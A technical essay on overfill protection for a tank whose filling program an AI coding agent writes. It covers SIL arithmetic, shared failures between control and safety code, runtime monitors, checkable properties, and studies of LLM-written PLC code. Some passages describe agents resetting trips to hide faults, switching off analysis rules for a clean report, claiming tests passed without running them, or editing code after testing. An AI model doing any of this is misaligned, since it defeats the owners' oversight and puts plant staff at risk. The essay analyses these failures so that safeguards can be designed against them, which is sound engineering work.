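| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The trip therefore needs SIL 2. Suppose that the switch, the safety logic and XV1 together have a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour that only a test would reveal, and that a technician tests the whole trip once a year. A failure can happen at any time between tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the test interval T. The average PFD is then about λT/2, or 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is within the SIL 2 range. The expected frequency of overflows is 0.0876 × 4.4 × 10⁻³ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or about one in 2,600 years.

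A failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour is hard to achieve for a complete trip. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) uses illustrative rates of 10⁻⁶ for a sensor, 10⁻⁷ for the logic and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a valve. These add up to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. With a yearly test, that total gives a PFD of 0.018, which is only SIL 1. The tank's owner would then have to test the trip about every four months.

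The test also has to include the valve. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, describes a valve with a PFD of 0.032 when it is fully tested every four years. Also moving the valve part of the way every three months lowers the PFD to 0.015, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because they don't check whether the valve closes fully. Similarly, an agent that tests the tank's trip by forcing its input to "false" exercises the logic but would not detect a stuck float or a leaking XV1.

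A second stop at 4.3 metres in the agent's filling program would not count as another protection layer, because it would read the same LT1. Marszal explains in a later Kenexis episode that a layer can't count if the failure that starts the accident also disables it. Counting the stop would wrongly relax the trip's target to SIL 1, because IEC 61511 allows an ordinary control system a risk reduction of up to 10 as a protection layer.

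### What happens if the code provokes the trip every week

Suppose the tank fills once a week and the agent copies the wrong range for LT1, so that the high-high switch has to end every fill. This raises the demands on the trip from 0.0876 to 52 a year. If somebody repairs the trip after each overflow, each of its failures can cause at most one overflow. The trip fails 0.00876 times a year, so it can cause at most 0.00876 overflows a year. Multiplying 52 by the PFD gives 0.23, which is therefore too high.

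King gives a formula that works for rare and frequent demands on a single-channel trip, where D is the number of demands a year:

overflows per year = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))

If DT/2 is small, the bracket is roughly DT/2 and the result is the familiar demand rate times PFD. If DT/2 is large, the exponential vanishes and the result is λ, the failure rate of the trip. For the tank, with λ at 0.00876 a year and T at one year, the formula gives:

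| Demands per year | Demand rate × PFD | Overflows per year by King's formula | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0876 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 7 |
| 12 | 5.3 × 10⁻² | 8.7 × 10⁻³ | 17.5 |
| 52 | 0.23 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 17.5 |

With weekly demands on the trip, overflows are about 17 times as frequent as the owner will tolerate, although the trip is no worse than before and shares no parts with the filling program. The yearly test is now almost useless, because any failure of the trip is revealed within a week, when the next fill overflows the tank. Even faults much rarer than one a week would miss the target, which allows only about one demand every eight and a half years.

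Testing more often would be a poor remedy. To meet the target with weekly demands, a technician would have to test the trip about every 20 hours. Lundteigen and colleagues similarly find that a flare system with 20 demands a year would need 36 tests a year. They call testing this often unrealistic and warn that it would wear out the devices.

A more reliable trip would help, but it would cost far more than correcting one number in the filling program. If the trip has to act every week, its own failures must stay below 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate is in SIL 3, which normally requires redundant hardware. A trip with 10⁻⁶ failures per hour is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. HSE's *Control systems* accordingly says that designers should consider how ordinary control systems fail if those failures can raise the demand on the safety system.

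The owner can also treat every trip as evidence about the code. If the assumed rate of 0.0876 demands a year were correct, the chance of two or more in the same year would be about 0.4 percent, so a second trip within a year is good reason to stop filling until someone finds the cause. HSE says that protection systems should indicate when they have had to act, and that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification. An agent with permission to reset the trip and resume filling could hide a weekly fault for months.

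### Why a programming fault has no failure rate

A programming error in the agent's code is a systematic fault, and IEC's 2003 text rules out failure rates for such faults because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to the failure. The same formula therefore can't include a failure rate for the code. If the program contains the wrong range, every fill goes too high, so the number of failures a year depends on how often the plant fills the tank. A second PLC running the same program would make the same mistake at the same moment.

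An analyst could instead estimate the chance that a delivered program contains such a fault. If 1.5 percent of the agent's filling programs triggered the trip every week and the rest behaved as assumed, the average tank would just meet the target. But no vendor has published the actual percentage. Even with a reliable figure, the average would combine many tanks that overflow less often than the target with a few that overflow 17 times too often. An owner needs to know which kind of tank the plant has, and can find out only by checking the delivered program.

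### One agent for both programs

The multiplication in the overflow calculation assumes that the trip fails independently of the filling program. *Chemical Processing*, a trade magazine, warns that most methods of choosing a SIL make this assumption. If it is false, they set the target too low.

The high-high switch is fixed at 4.6 metres, so a wrong transmitter range can't affect it. Suppose the designers had instead used a second transmitter of the same type as LT1, and one agent had written both programs from the same signal list, which wrongly gives the range as 0 to 4 metres. When the tank is full to the brim, both programs compute a level of 4.0 metres. The filling program starts to close V1 only then, so the tank overflows on its first fill while the valve moves. Both programs run exactly as written, but the safety program can't prevent the overflow because it acts only at 4.6 metres,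 a level it can never compute.

Even rare errors of this kind would cause most of the overflows. If a fraction β of the filling program's failures also disabled the trip, the tank would overflow 0.0876 × (β + 0.0044) times a year. To meet the target, β could be at most 0.0013, or about one shared error in 750 failures, and nobody could show by testing that an agent stays below that.

IEC 61511 requires designers to assess common causes of failure between the control system and the protection layers. The notes in its 2016 edition, as read out by Marszal, list application programming, program databases and engineering tools among the things to consider. The 2003 text is stricter about access. If safety and ordinary functions share a system, programming access to the ordinary software must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. Separate hardware satisfies neither point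 if the same agent can write to both controllers. The 61508 Association (2023) reports that "integrated" control and safety systems, which share tools, are increasingly common, although few plants yet run both functions in one logic controller.

### Four ways to build the protection

A hard-wired trip contains no software, so no download can change it. This makes it the strongest protection against an agent with too much access. The contact of the high-high switch is wired in series with the coil that holds XV1 open. At 4.6 metres the contact opens, the coil loses power and a spring closes the valve. A broken cable has the same effect. HSE prefers simple technical solutions to complex ones and recommends different technologies for layers that must not fail together. An electrician can still mount the switch at the wrong height, especially if the agent produced the drawing. A plain relay circuit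 doesn't report its own faults, so it depends on regular tests. It also becomes unwieldy when the trip point must be calculated, such as the permitted temperature at each step of a chemical batch.

For such cases the owner can buy a safety controller with finished, certified function blocks and let the agent fill in only their settings. IEC calls this a "fixed program language", in which users can adjust only a few parameters. A high-level trip might have five: the input address, the trip height, the meaning of the signal, a delay and the type of reset. A checking program can compare five values with the switch's data sheet and the approved trip list far more easily than it can judge free-form code. But a wrong trip height still disables the function, and HSE counts parameter settings as software. The block's certification is also no evidence that the agent connected it to the right switch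 and valve.

A runtime monitor lets the agent write the filling program but overrides the program's commands when they become dangerous. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that has not been fully verified with a simple, fully verified one, and switches to the simple one while that controller can still keep the plant safe. Suppose the tank's level rises by at most 2 millimetres a second and the monitor needs 30 seconds to detect a problem and stop the flow. The liquid can rise another 6 centimetres in that time, so the monitor has to step in by 4.54 metres to keep the level below the trip. It then closes V1, stops P1 and returns control to the agent's program once the level has fallen below 4 metres.

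The monitor needs its own level sensor, and the agent must have no way to change or bypass it. The monitor can then bring the demand rate on the trip back down. Lundteigen and colleagues suggest that analysts treat the failure of a frequently used protection as the event that starts the accident sequence. If the monitor stops the weekly overfill and itself fails at most 0.0876 times a year, the trip is again needed at most 0.0876 times a year, provided that somebody repairs the monitor after the first trip. The expected frequency of overflows returns to 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, without any credit for the agent's code. To claim a lower failure rate for the monitor, the owner would have to build it as part of the safety system.

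A monitor protects only against the dangers its designers listed, so one that checks only the level will let P1 run against a closed valve. A monitor is also much harder to design for a plant that can't just stop. In a reactor that generates its own heat, the simple controller has to keep the cooling running, and the switching rule depends on an accurate model of how fast the temperature can rise. Monitors can also hide faults. If a monitor steps in every week and nobody counts the interventions, the plant seems to run normally even though its program is faulty. ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety includes supervision functions and switching among its measures for systems that contain AI. The same structure works around ordinary code, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

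The agent could also write the safety logic. This offers the most flexibility, particularly in plants with hundreds of interdependent trips, and an agent might apply a table of causes and actions more consistently than a tired engineer. But this option relies entirely on verification to catch errors, including the evidence that IEC 61508 requires for a T3 tool, and it reintroduces the common cause of failure if the same agent writes the control program. Using a second agent for the safety logic would help only to the extent that its errors differ from the first agent's.

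There is little reason to accept that burden for the tank. A hard-wired trip can close XV1 and stop P1, and a monitor with its own sensor can keep a bad filling program from triggering the trip. People would still have to determine the numbers both depend on, such as the 4.6 metres and the fastest possible rise in level, and state them precisely enough to check the finished system against them.

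## Turning requirements into statements a machine can check

People can write down the 4.6-metre trip height as a number, but most of what they want from the tank reaches the agent as prose, lists and drawings. A checking tool can't compare a program with those directly. It needs properties, which are statements about the program's behaviour exact enough that every possible run either satisfies or violates them.

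### What each document contributes

The signal list is the easiest document to turn into checkable statements. Its row for LT1 contains an address, a data type, a unit and a range. From that row, a short script can generate the property that the program must convert 4 milliamps to 0 metres and 20 milliamps to 5 metres. The script can do this for thousands of signals, but it will also copy any wrong ranges in the list.

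A piping and instrumentation diagram shows which pipes connect which equipment. P1 pumps into the line that contains V1, so a simple rule gives the property that P1 may run only while V1 is open. The same rule applies to XV1, as in the hazard study. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2020 researchers had derived interlocks from such diagrams in four large case studies.

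A cause-and-effect table is close to logic. Each row is a cause, each column is an action, and a mark in a cell links the two. The row for high-high level has marks under "close XV1" and "cut power to P1", and each mark becomes one property. Blank cells are harder to convert because a blank can mean that the cause must not trigger the action, or that nobody considered the combination. Many tables also omit how quickly the action must follow and what may reset it.

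The control narrative is a prose description of how the plant should behave. Contractors write it for the future owner, usually without a particular control system in mind, and it can run from 5 to more than 500 pages. Koziolek and colleagues warn that narratives may be inexact, inconsistent and incomplete. In their sample text, a level transmitter gives a "permissive signal" that allows acid into a reactor only when it is between 20 and 90 percent full, but the system is also described as "interlocked". Engineers often use "permissive" for a condition that must hold before an operation starts, and "interlock" for one that also stops the operation if the condition fails partway through. The property to check therefore depends on which meaning is intended. Taken literally, the text also rules out adding acid to an empty reactor, so the first fill needs another liquid or an exception.

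### Four properties for the tank

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In the table below, G means "in every scan" and F≤10s means "at some point within the next 10 seconds". The arrow means "if … then", and ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". I is the current from LT1 in milliamps, and `ValveFault` is an alarm.

| Property | In plain words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
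| Pump interlock | P1 runs only while the switch confirms that V1 is open. | G (RunP1 → V1IsOpen) |
| Stop level | At 4 metres or above, the program closes V1 and stops P1. | G (I ≥ 16.8 → ¬OpenV1 ∧ ¬RunP1) |
| Valve alarm | Within 10 seconds of any command to open V1, the switch confirms it, the program withdraws the command, or an alarm comes on. | G (OpenV1 → F≤10s (V1IsOpen ∨ ¬OpenV1 ∨ ValveFault)) |
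| Sensor failure | If LT1's current is below 3.6 or above 21 milliamps, the program closes V1 and stops P1. | G (I < 3.6 ∨ I > 21 → ¬OpenV1 ∧ ¬RunP1) |

The stop-level property refers to the current, not the program's variable `Level`. On LT1's scale, 4 metres corresponds to 4 + 16 × 4/5 = 16.8 milliamps. A program with the faulty range of 0 to 4 metres computes only 3.2 metres at that current and keeps filling, which violates the property. If the property were written as "when `Level` is at least 4.0" instead, the faulty program would satisfy it.

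The four-line filling program satisfies the pump interlock but has no valve alarm, and it also mishandles sensor failure. A broken cable gives 0 milliamps, which the program converts to −1.25 metres. Because this is below the 1.5-metre start level, the program starts filling and continues until the high-high trip stops it. The program still matches the narrative exactly, because the narrative gives only the start and stop levels.

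Even the sensor-failure property covers only failures that show up in the current. If LT1 sticks at 3 metres, it sends a normal 13.6 milliamps. To catch that, the program would have to detect that the reading isn't rising during a fill, and somebody would have to know how slowly the level can rise while the downstream process draws liquid off.

### How far a language model gets with the prose

Spec2Control, which Koziolek and colleagues built at the automation company ABB, generates control logic directly from the narrative. It splits the narrative into sections. For each section, a language model selects function blocks and a standard control strategy from a library, connects the blocks and sets their alarm limits. Ordinary code then draws the result as a function block diagram. The researchers tested it on 65 sections from ten narratives for plants such as a refinery and a steelworks. Customers'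 narratives are confidential, so a language model wrote these ten from textbook passages and piping diagrams, and experienced engineers checked them.

With GPT-5, the system identified every control strategy correctly. It made 98.6 percent of their connections correctly, judged against expert-reviewed diagrams. It also set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly, and in the other five cases it missed a value or entered one that wasn't in the narrative. An invented stop level for the tank would still compile, so only a check against the correct value from another source would catch it.

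The 98.6 percent covers only about 200 connections, roughly three per diagram, although a diagram can have as many as 68. The researchers didn't score the "glue logic" between the blocks, such as AND, OR and timers, because engineers can write it correctly in many ways. Interlocks consist largely of this logic, so most of the tank's pump interlock would not be scored. The researchers report that the model turned interlock sentences into correct Boolean expressions but sometimes left out safety features, such as permitted ranges, that their small library didn't support well.

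The claimed saving of 94 to 96 percent of engineers' effort leaves out the time spent reviewing diagrams, which both methods need. The researchers estimated that reviewing one diagram takes a median of 42.8 minutes and that building it by hand takes two to three times as long, or 86 to 128 minutes. They compared the building time with 5 minutes of corrections to the generated diagram. Adding 42.8 minutes of review to both methods reduces the saving to between 63 and 72 percent. An owner who skips the review gets the larger saving but loses the step meant to find wrong connections.

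Nobody ran the 65 diagrams against a simulated plant. The tests also left out start-up and shutdown sequences and merging with existing logic. The inputs didn't include signal lists or piping diagrams, and none of the narratives contradicted themselves, because people had reviewed the texts beforehand. In trials on commercial projects, the team reports the same quality for self-contained sections with a single strategy and no sequences.

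### When the code and its properties share a mistake

An agent could write the properties as well as the code, and a tool could then check the code against the properties. Agents4PLC, a research system, works this way. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of it, using GPT-5.5, on tasks in a simulated factory. One program satisfied the properties the system had written for it but could never finish its job.

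A gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver that was ready for it. According to the task description, input X22 meant that the receiver had received the workpiece, but the agent took it to mean that the receiver was ready. Its program therefore opened the gripper only when X22 was true. The program satisfied two generated properties that contained the same misreading. One made X22 a condition for the opening command, and the other required X22 to be true whenever the gripper opened before the task was complete.

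The gripper would let go only when X22 was true, but in the simulated plant X22 started false and could become true only after the gripper had let go. Kim and colleagues ran the program under three sets of conditions, for 1,600 scans each, and the gripper stayed closed throughout. The checking tool had missed this deadlock because it had no model of the plant and let every input change at any time. Its analysis therefore included runs in which X22 became true by itself, which the real receiver could never produce.

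The tank could fail in the same way. An agent that takes `V1IsOpen` to mean "the line is ready" might write `OpenV1 := Filling AND V1IsOpen` and the property G (OpenV1 → V1IsOpen). The property holds, but V1 never opens, because the switch sets `V1IsOpen` only after the valve has opened. A dry tank is safe, and the gripper program broke no safety rule either. But if an agent read the high-high switch's signal backwards, the safety logic could satisfy its properties and still leave XV1 open at 4.6 metres.

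The gripper case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. Only 11 of the 100 programs from this workflow had all their properties verified. Those 11 completed their tasks in 37 of 40 simulated runs, and all three failures came from the gripper program.

### Deriving the properties separately

The obvious remedy is to write the properties before the code exists, or at least without seeing it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect on software tests in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models solve Python exercises, kept faulty solutions whose errors were not too obvious, and asked the models for tests. Writing the tests before any code, rather than after the faulty code, raised the share of faults found from about 14 percent to 25 percent, which still left three quarters undetected. Asking the models to reason step by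 step made no difference.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with formal specifications, which are sets of properties for a proof tool. Language models wrote specifications from the requirements and code of 1,403 small C programs, 903 of which were wrong. A faithful specification should make the proof fail for a wrong program, but some let wrong programs pass because they demanded too little or described what the code did instead of what it was required to do. Having the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before it saw the code didn't fully solve the problem. C programs often need properties about their internal loops, which is a reason to show the model the code. The tank's four properties refer only to inputs and outputs, so whoever writes them needs the signal list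 but not the program.

A second agent from another vendor adds only some independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs from different models often failed different tests because of the same fault. One fault was concentrated in four models, which produced 209 of the 254 programs that had it, and the strongest models avoided it. Two agents that read the same faulty signal list will also share its errors, even if they were trained differently. For the stop-level property, taking 16.8 from the transmitter's data sheet therefore matters more than which model writes the formula.

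### Checking the checks

Separately written properties can still be wrong. The Agents4PLC benchmark has 117 programming tasks, with properties for judging the solutions. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had PLC engineers audit it in three rounds before reusing it in *SemaPLC*. The engineers found defective checks in 43 tasks, more than a third. A further review, which also clarified vague requirements, brought the number of revised tasks to 53. The repaired benchmark contained 607 properties.

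The defects included wrong constants, contradictions, tautologies, thresholds with no basis in the requirement, and duplicates. Every program passes a tautology such as "P1 runs or P1 does not run". No program can satisfy a contradiction, so an agent will keep rewriting correct code until its budget runs out. A wrong constant can do more damage, because an agent that repairs its code until the check passes will turn a correct program into a wrong one. This would happen if the property put the stop level at 18 milliamps, or 4.375 metres, and also required V1 to stay open until then. Nobody would have known that the benchmark was marking some correct programs as failures without the engineers. An owner who drops code review will still need somebody to review the properties, though that is much less to read, at about five properties per task in this benchmark.

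Part of that review can be automatic. Engineers can plant known errors in a program and see whether the properties reject it. For the tank, the results would look like this:

| Wrong program | Rejected by |
|---|---|
| Pump starts without checking V1 | Pump interlock |
| Range of LT1 is 0 to 4 metres | Stop level |
| No alarm when V1 fails to open | Valve alarm |
| Broken cable counts as low level | Sensor failure |
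| All outputs stay off forever | None |
| Filling stops at 3 metres | None |

The last two rows show a gap in the four properties. Each one forbids something or requires an alarm, but none requires the tank to fill. Two more properties would close the gap. When the signal is healthy and at or below 8.8 milliamps (1.5 metres), V1 must open, and once open it must stay open until the signal reaches 16.8 milliamps. Proof tools do not warn about such gaps. In an example in *Spec-Harness* (2026), a tool accepted a specification that covered only part of what a function should do, and it would also have accepted an empty one.

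*MutDafny* (2025) planted errors in 794 programs written in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside the code. It generated 118,458 altered programs, and the specifications rejected 82 percent of them on average. Of the 284 accepted programs that the researchers examined, 77 pointed to real weaknesses in the specifications, but 157 behaved exactly like their originals, so accepting them was correct. Swapping the first two lines of the tank-filling program likewise changes nothing, because the level can't be below 1.5 metres and above 4 metres at once. Somebody has to sort such cases from the real gaps, so *DafnyCert* (2026) treats such a rejection rate as only a rough guide.

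The properties must also accept correct programs. Kim and colleagues tested the rules of their simulated factory with 542 deliberately wrong programs and 72 correct alternative solutions. Testing the agent's properties on a correct solution to the gripper task would have exposed the misreading, because they would have rejected it. But a new plant has no known correct program to test with.

### Templates and compulsory questions

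Requirements written in ordinary language often leave their timing implicit. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gives "unless" as an example of a word whose timing a translator has to work out. The sentence "V1 stays open unless the level reaches 4 metres" doesn't specify whether V1 may reopen when the level falls back to 3.99 metres.

Requirement templates make the writer state some of these choices explicitly. In FRET, a tool from NASA, the writer fills in fields for the operating mode, the condition, the component, the timing and the required response, and the tool generates the temporal logic. The sensor-failure property would read roughly: "Whenever LT1's current is below 3.6 or above 21 milliamps, the filling program shall immediately satisfy V1 closed and P1 stopped." *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which uses the tool to turn a hazard analysis for a dressing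 robot into requirements, lists the component and the response as compulsory but not the timing. An owner would do well to require the timing too. PLCverif, a tool from the physics laboratory CERN for checking PLC programs, offers patterns that each have a fixed translation into logic, according to *PLCverif* (2022).

FRET can also check whether any program could meet all the requirements together. Suppose the filling rule says that V1 must open at any current up to 8.8 milliamps. That rule contradicts the sensor-failure property at 0 milliamps, so no program can satisfy both. The check would find the conflict before anyone wrote code, and the author would limit the filling rule to currents of at least 3.6 milliamps. But no template can check whether 10 seconds is the right time for V1, or whether `V1IsOpen` means what its name suggests.

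An agent can ask about such things if it recognises that it doesn't know them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 incomplete orders for ordinary software, based on freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. Nine models could question a simulated client who had the full requirements, and another model checked the client's answers. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, then scored 87.5 percent on questions about what the client wanted, and 67 percent of its programs passed all acceptance tests. A model could therefore get good answers and still misunderstand the job, and a real plant owner will not have a complete list of requirements to answer from. *ClarEval* (2026) found that coding agents had particular trouble with ambiguous terms.

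It is safer to make some questions compulsory, even when the text seems clear. For every input, the agent would have to establish what "true" means, whether the signal comes before or after the action it belongs to, and what value it takes when the cable breaks. For every limit, it would have to name the document the number came from. Tu and colleagues give their agent such a checklist, which covers faulty sensors, calibrated ranges and the ways an operator can bypass a condition. The gripper agent would probably never have asked about X22 unprompted, since the description already contained the answer. Having to establish whether the signal comes before or after the release might have made it reread the description.

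### What the documents leave out

In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) connected a language model to a demonstration plant at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. They gave the model the signal list, the table of signal names and existing programs. Even for this simple plant, the lists didn't convey the physical layout or what the signals meant. The researchers had to explain where the magazines stood, that a sensor reads "true" when its magazine is loaded, that the discs travel to the right, and in what order they pass the actuators. They describe only one plant and haven't yet measured how much the explanations improved the code.

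ABB's engineers met the same problem on commercial projects. Koziolek and colleagues report that they had to interview experienced control engineers to learn how to use the function block libraries properly. Kim and colleagues wrote their 100 task descriptions to be complete, including starting positions, response times, the meaning of each sensor and the required order of events. They still revised 18 of them after four practitioners read them.

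For the tank, the missing facts could include the height of LT1's connection above the tank floor. If it is 30 centimetres up, the transmitter reads zero with liquid still below it, and every level in the program is 30 centimetres too low. The signal list wouldn't show this height, and the piping diagram isn't drawn to scale. These documents also wouldn't show that operators drain the tank for cleaning every month, or that V1 takes 14 seconds to open on a cold morning, which would set off the 10-second alarm at every fill. The operators know about the cleaning, but the opening time may remain unknown until someone measures it on the installed valve.

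## Compiling, testing and keeping evidence tied to the delivered code

The owner can check the program as soon as the agent has written it, although nobody can time the installed valve until the plant exists. The usual order, from least to most effort, is to compare the code with the requirement, search it for risky patterns, compile it within the whole project, and then run it with artificial inputs. Each check finds faults that the earlier ones miss. The passing results must also come from the exact version of the file that goes into the controller, since an agent can change that file in seconds.

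### Reading and searching the code

In 2026, engineers at Midea, a Chinese household appliance maker, and the robot manufacturer KUKA published SemaPLC, a system that runs three of these checks on an agent's code before accepting it. The first is a specification review, in which the agent follows a checklist written by Tu and colleagues. The agent looks for every device and signal named in the requirement, checks that the program calls each timer and function block in every scan, and traces each output back to the line that sets it. It also checks whether each limit includes the limit value itself and which command takes priority when two apply at once.

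For the tank, this review should show that the four-line filling program never sets the `ValveFault` alarm, which a compiler would not report. But the agent is reviewing its own work, so if it took `V1IsOpen` to mean "the line is ready" when writing the code, it will probably read the name the same way in the review.

Static analysis doesn't depend on the agent's reading. Control Design's *PLCopen Software Construction Guidelines released* (2016) reports that the first coding guidelines from PLCopen, an industry association, contain 63 rules. *Static Analysis* from CODESYS, whose programming system runs on many brands of controller, lists automatic checks for about half of those rules. Some of the others, such as "Applications shall be well designed", are too vague for any tool to check.

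One PLCopen rule requires a program to write each physical output only once per cycle. Beckhoff's *Rules*, a list from a German maker of controllers, includes a check that flags outputs written in more than one place. It would catch the maintenance line that sets `RunP1` a second time and lets the pump run against a closed valve. As a remedy, Beckhoff recommends calculating the value in an auxiliary variable and assigning it to the output at the end of the cycle. An agent that followed this advice mechanically would produce:

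```
PumpCmd := Filling AND V1IsOpen;
IF ManualStart THEN PumpCmd := TRUE; END_IF;
RunP1 := PumpCmd;
```

The warning disappears, but the pump can still run against a closed valve. The rule detects only a pattern that often accompanies a fault. Other rules find unreachable code, possible division by zero, and variables that two tasks write at once, but none of them would detect that LT1's range is wrong.

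An agent can also get a clean report by turning a rule off. CODESYS lets programmers disable rules for a few lines with an instruction in the code, which is useful when an engineer has a good reason. Beckhoff doesn't allow this for the rule on multiple writes. An owner without reviewers could treat every instruction that disables a rule as a failed check unless somebody approved it beforehand.

### Compiling for the right controller

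A function block that compiles on its own can still fail in the project, for instance because the valve switch is named `V1_Open` in the project but `V1IsOpen` in the block. SemaPLC therefore looks up the project's existing names, blocks and conventions before the agent writes anything, and compiles the new logic with the rest of the project.

Suppliers' dialects make this harder. A timer written for a Siemens controller won't compile on one from Mitsubishi Electric, and language models are trained on little code in either dialect. In *AutoPLC*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own wrote code that compiled for 15 percent of the functions in a Siemens library and 58 percent of those in a CODESYS library. The rate rose to 93 percent for both libraries when the AutoPLC system gave the same model a catalogue of the supplier's functions, similar finished programs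 and up to three rounds of error messages from the supplier's own compiler.

Far fewer programs worked than compiled. When researchers ran 71 of AutoPLC's CODESYS programs, only 35 passed all their tests. Engineers who read other samples found faults that compilers do not check for. In one program, an interlock between forward and reverse rotation relied on the state of a button, although the relay behind it reacts with a delay. The tank's program would have the same fault if it started P1 on the command to open V1 instead of waiting for the switch.

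A higher compilation rate doesn't guarantee a better program. In *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025) trained a small model for Mitsubishi's dialect. Of its programs, 86 percent compiled, compared with 73 percent for the much larger GPT-4.1 with the same kind of reference material. Users still preferred GPT-4.1. The small model often wrote incoherent logic, including empty arrays that did nothing but caused no error.

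Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared eight models on 301 tasks. They ran each generated program and a correct reference program on the same inputs and compared their outputs after every scan. Across four methods of generating the code, 84 percent of the programs compiled but only 72 percent behaved correctly. When the models wrote the code directly, without extra tools, about one in eight of GPT-5.5's compiled programs failed, compared with one in seven for the older GPT-4o. Programs written directly passed 87 percent of the time when the reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49 percent when it had more than 80.

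The test also has to use the same toolchain as the plant. Kim and colleagues found that MATIEC, an open-source compiler, rejected 979 of the 2,200 programs their models had submitted. Chang and Khan (2026) found in *Trace2ST* that MATIEC converts a duration to a number in seconds, while their own software used milliseconds. The IEC standard leaves the choice to the supplier. If the tank program converts V1's opening time to a number and raises the alarm above 10, both compilers accept it, but it waits 10 seconds on one system and 10 milliseconds on the other.

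### Running the program with forced inputs

To see what the program does, a tester runs it on a software controller and forces its inputs, overriding the signals that would come from the plant. A test of the filling program could go through these steps in order:

| Step | Current from LT1 | Switch on V1 | Expected commands | Fault the step would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 mA (1.25 m) | Not open | Open V1, keep P1 off | Pump ignores the valve |
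| 2 | 8 mA (1.25 m) | Open | Keep V1 open, run P1 | Program never fills the tank |
| 3 | 12 mA (2.5 m) | Open | Keep V1 open, run P1 | Filling stops too early |
| 4 | 16.8 mA (4 m) | Open | Close V1, stop P1 | Wrong range for LT1 |
| 5 | 12 mA (2.5 m) | Not open | Keep both off | Filling restarts too early |
| 6 | 0 mA | Not open | Keep both off | Broken cable counts as low level |

Steps 3 and 5 send the same current but have opposite expected results, because the program stores whether it is filling. A test that resets the program before each input value can't check this stored state.

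None of the six steps sets `ManualStart`, so a program with the maintenance line would pass them all. Chang and Khan showed how misleading such gaps can be by asking Claude to reconstruct 47 PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs, without the original code. The reconstructions matched the recordings exactly in 43 cases and agreed with the original programs on 94 percent of scans with new random inputs. With inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, agreement fell to 83 percent, and for one pulse generator it fell from 100 percent to 13 percent. Most errors were in branches that the recordings did not exercise.

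The researchers also counted how many outputs changed at least once during a test, because an output that stays off trivially matches a correct program. An owner could require every output to switch on and off at least once before a test counts.

How often a test checks the outputs also affects how many faults it finds. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a program called a timer before giving it the current reading of a motion sensor, so a light came on one scan late and the output was wrong for only that scan. Checking only every fifth scan missed 34 of 157 faulty programs, and checking only the final scan missed 98. A single wrong scan can add an item to a count or set an alarm that stays on, though a pump that starts one scan late does no harm.

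The expected results in a test can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues had models write tests from the requirement before any code existed, then ran 138 of these test suites on the correct reference programs. The models got 84 percent of the expected values right, but the correct program passed every test in only 75 suites. Those 75 suites caught 73 percent of the faults that the researchers planted. *STMutants* (2026) provides 108 planted faults in 11 Structured Text programs for measuring how well tests catch faults.

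Forced inputs also don't respond to the program. For example, a tester who forces X22 on would see Kim and colleagues' gripper open as expected, even though the simulated plant never turned X22 on while the gripper was closed.

### The setpoint in the coking refinery

One of SemaPLC's test tasks comes from a description of a coking refinery. The program had to use a setpoint of 500 when a flow was too low and 2500 when a transmitter failed. If both happened at once, the transmitter fault took priority.

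Two earlier research systems, LLM4PLC and AutoPLC, produced code that didn't compile. SemaPLC's first version compiled but passed the same fixed setpoint to the control block whether or not the flow was low. When the runtime test forced the flow low, the program returned a setpoint of 2500 instead of 500. The agent changed the value the program passed to the block, recompiled it and repeated the tests. The program then returned the right setpoint in both situations.

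A third system, Agents4PLC, wrote code that compiled and contained both numbers. The code set 2500 for a transmitter fault, but a later line replaced this with 500 if the flow was also low. Tests of either condition alone would pass, so a tester would have to force both at once to see the error. Tu and colleagues found it by reading the code. The combination may not be rare, because if the failed transmitter is the one that measures the flow, a broken cable can look like both low flow and a transmitter fault.

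### How SemaPLC ties a verdict to a file

An agent may report that a test passed without running it, or change the code after testing it. SemaPLC's completion gate is designed to prevent both. The gate is ordinary software outside the language model, and the agent can't finish the job without passing it.

The developers first define which checks the program must pass. Each time the agent runs one, SemaPLC records the verdict and compares it with the log of the tools the agent used. If the log doesn't confirm a claimed pass, the verdict becomes "unchecked", which does not count as a pass. The gate accepts the program only when the current version meets the criteria for all the required checks.

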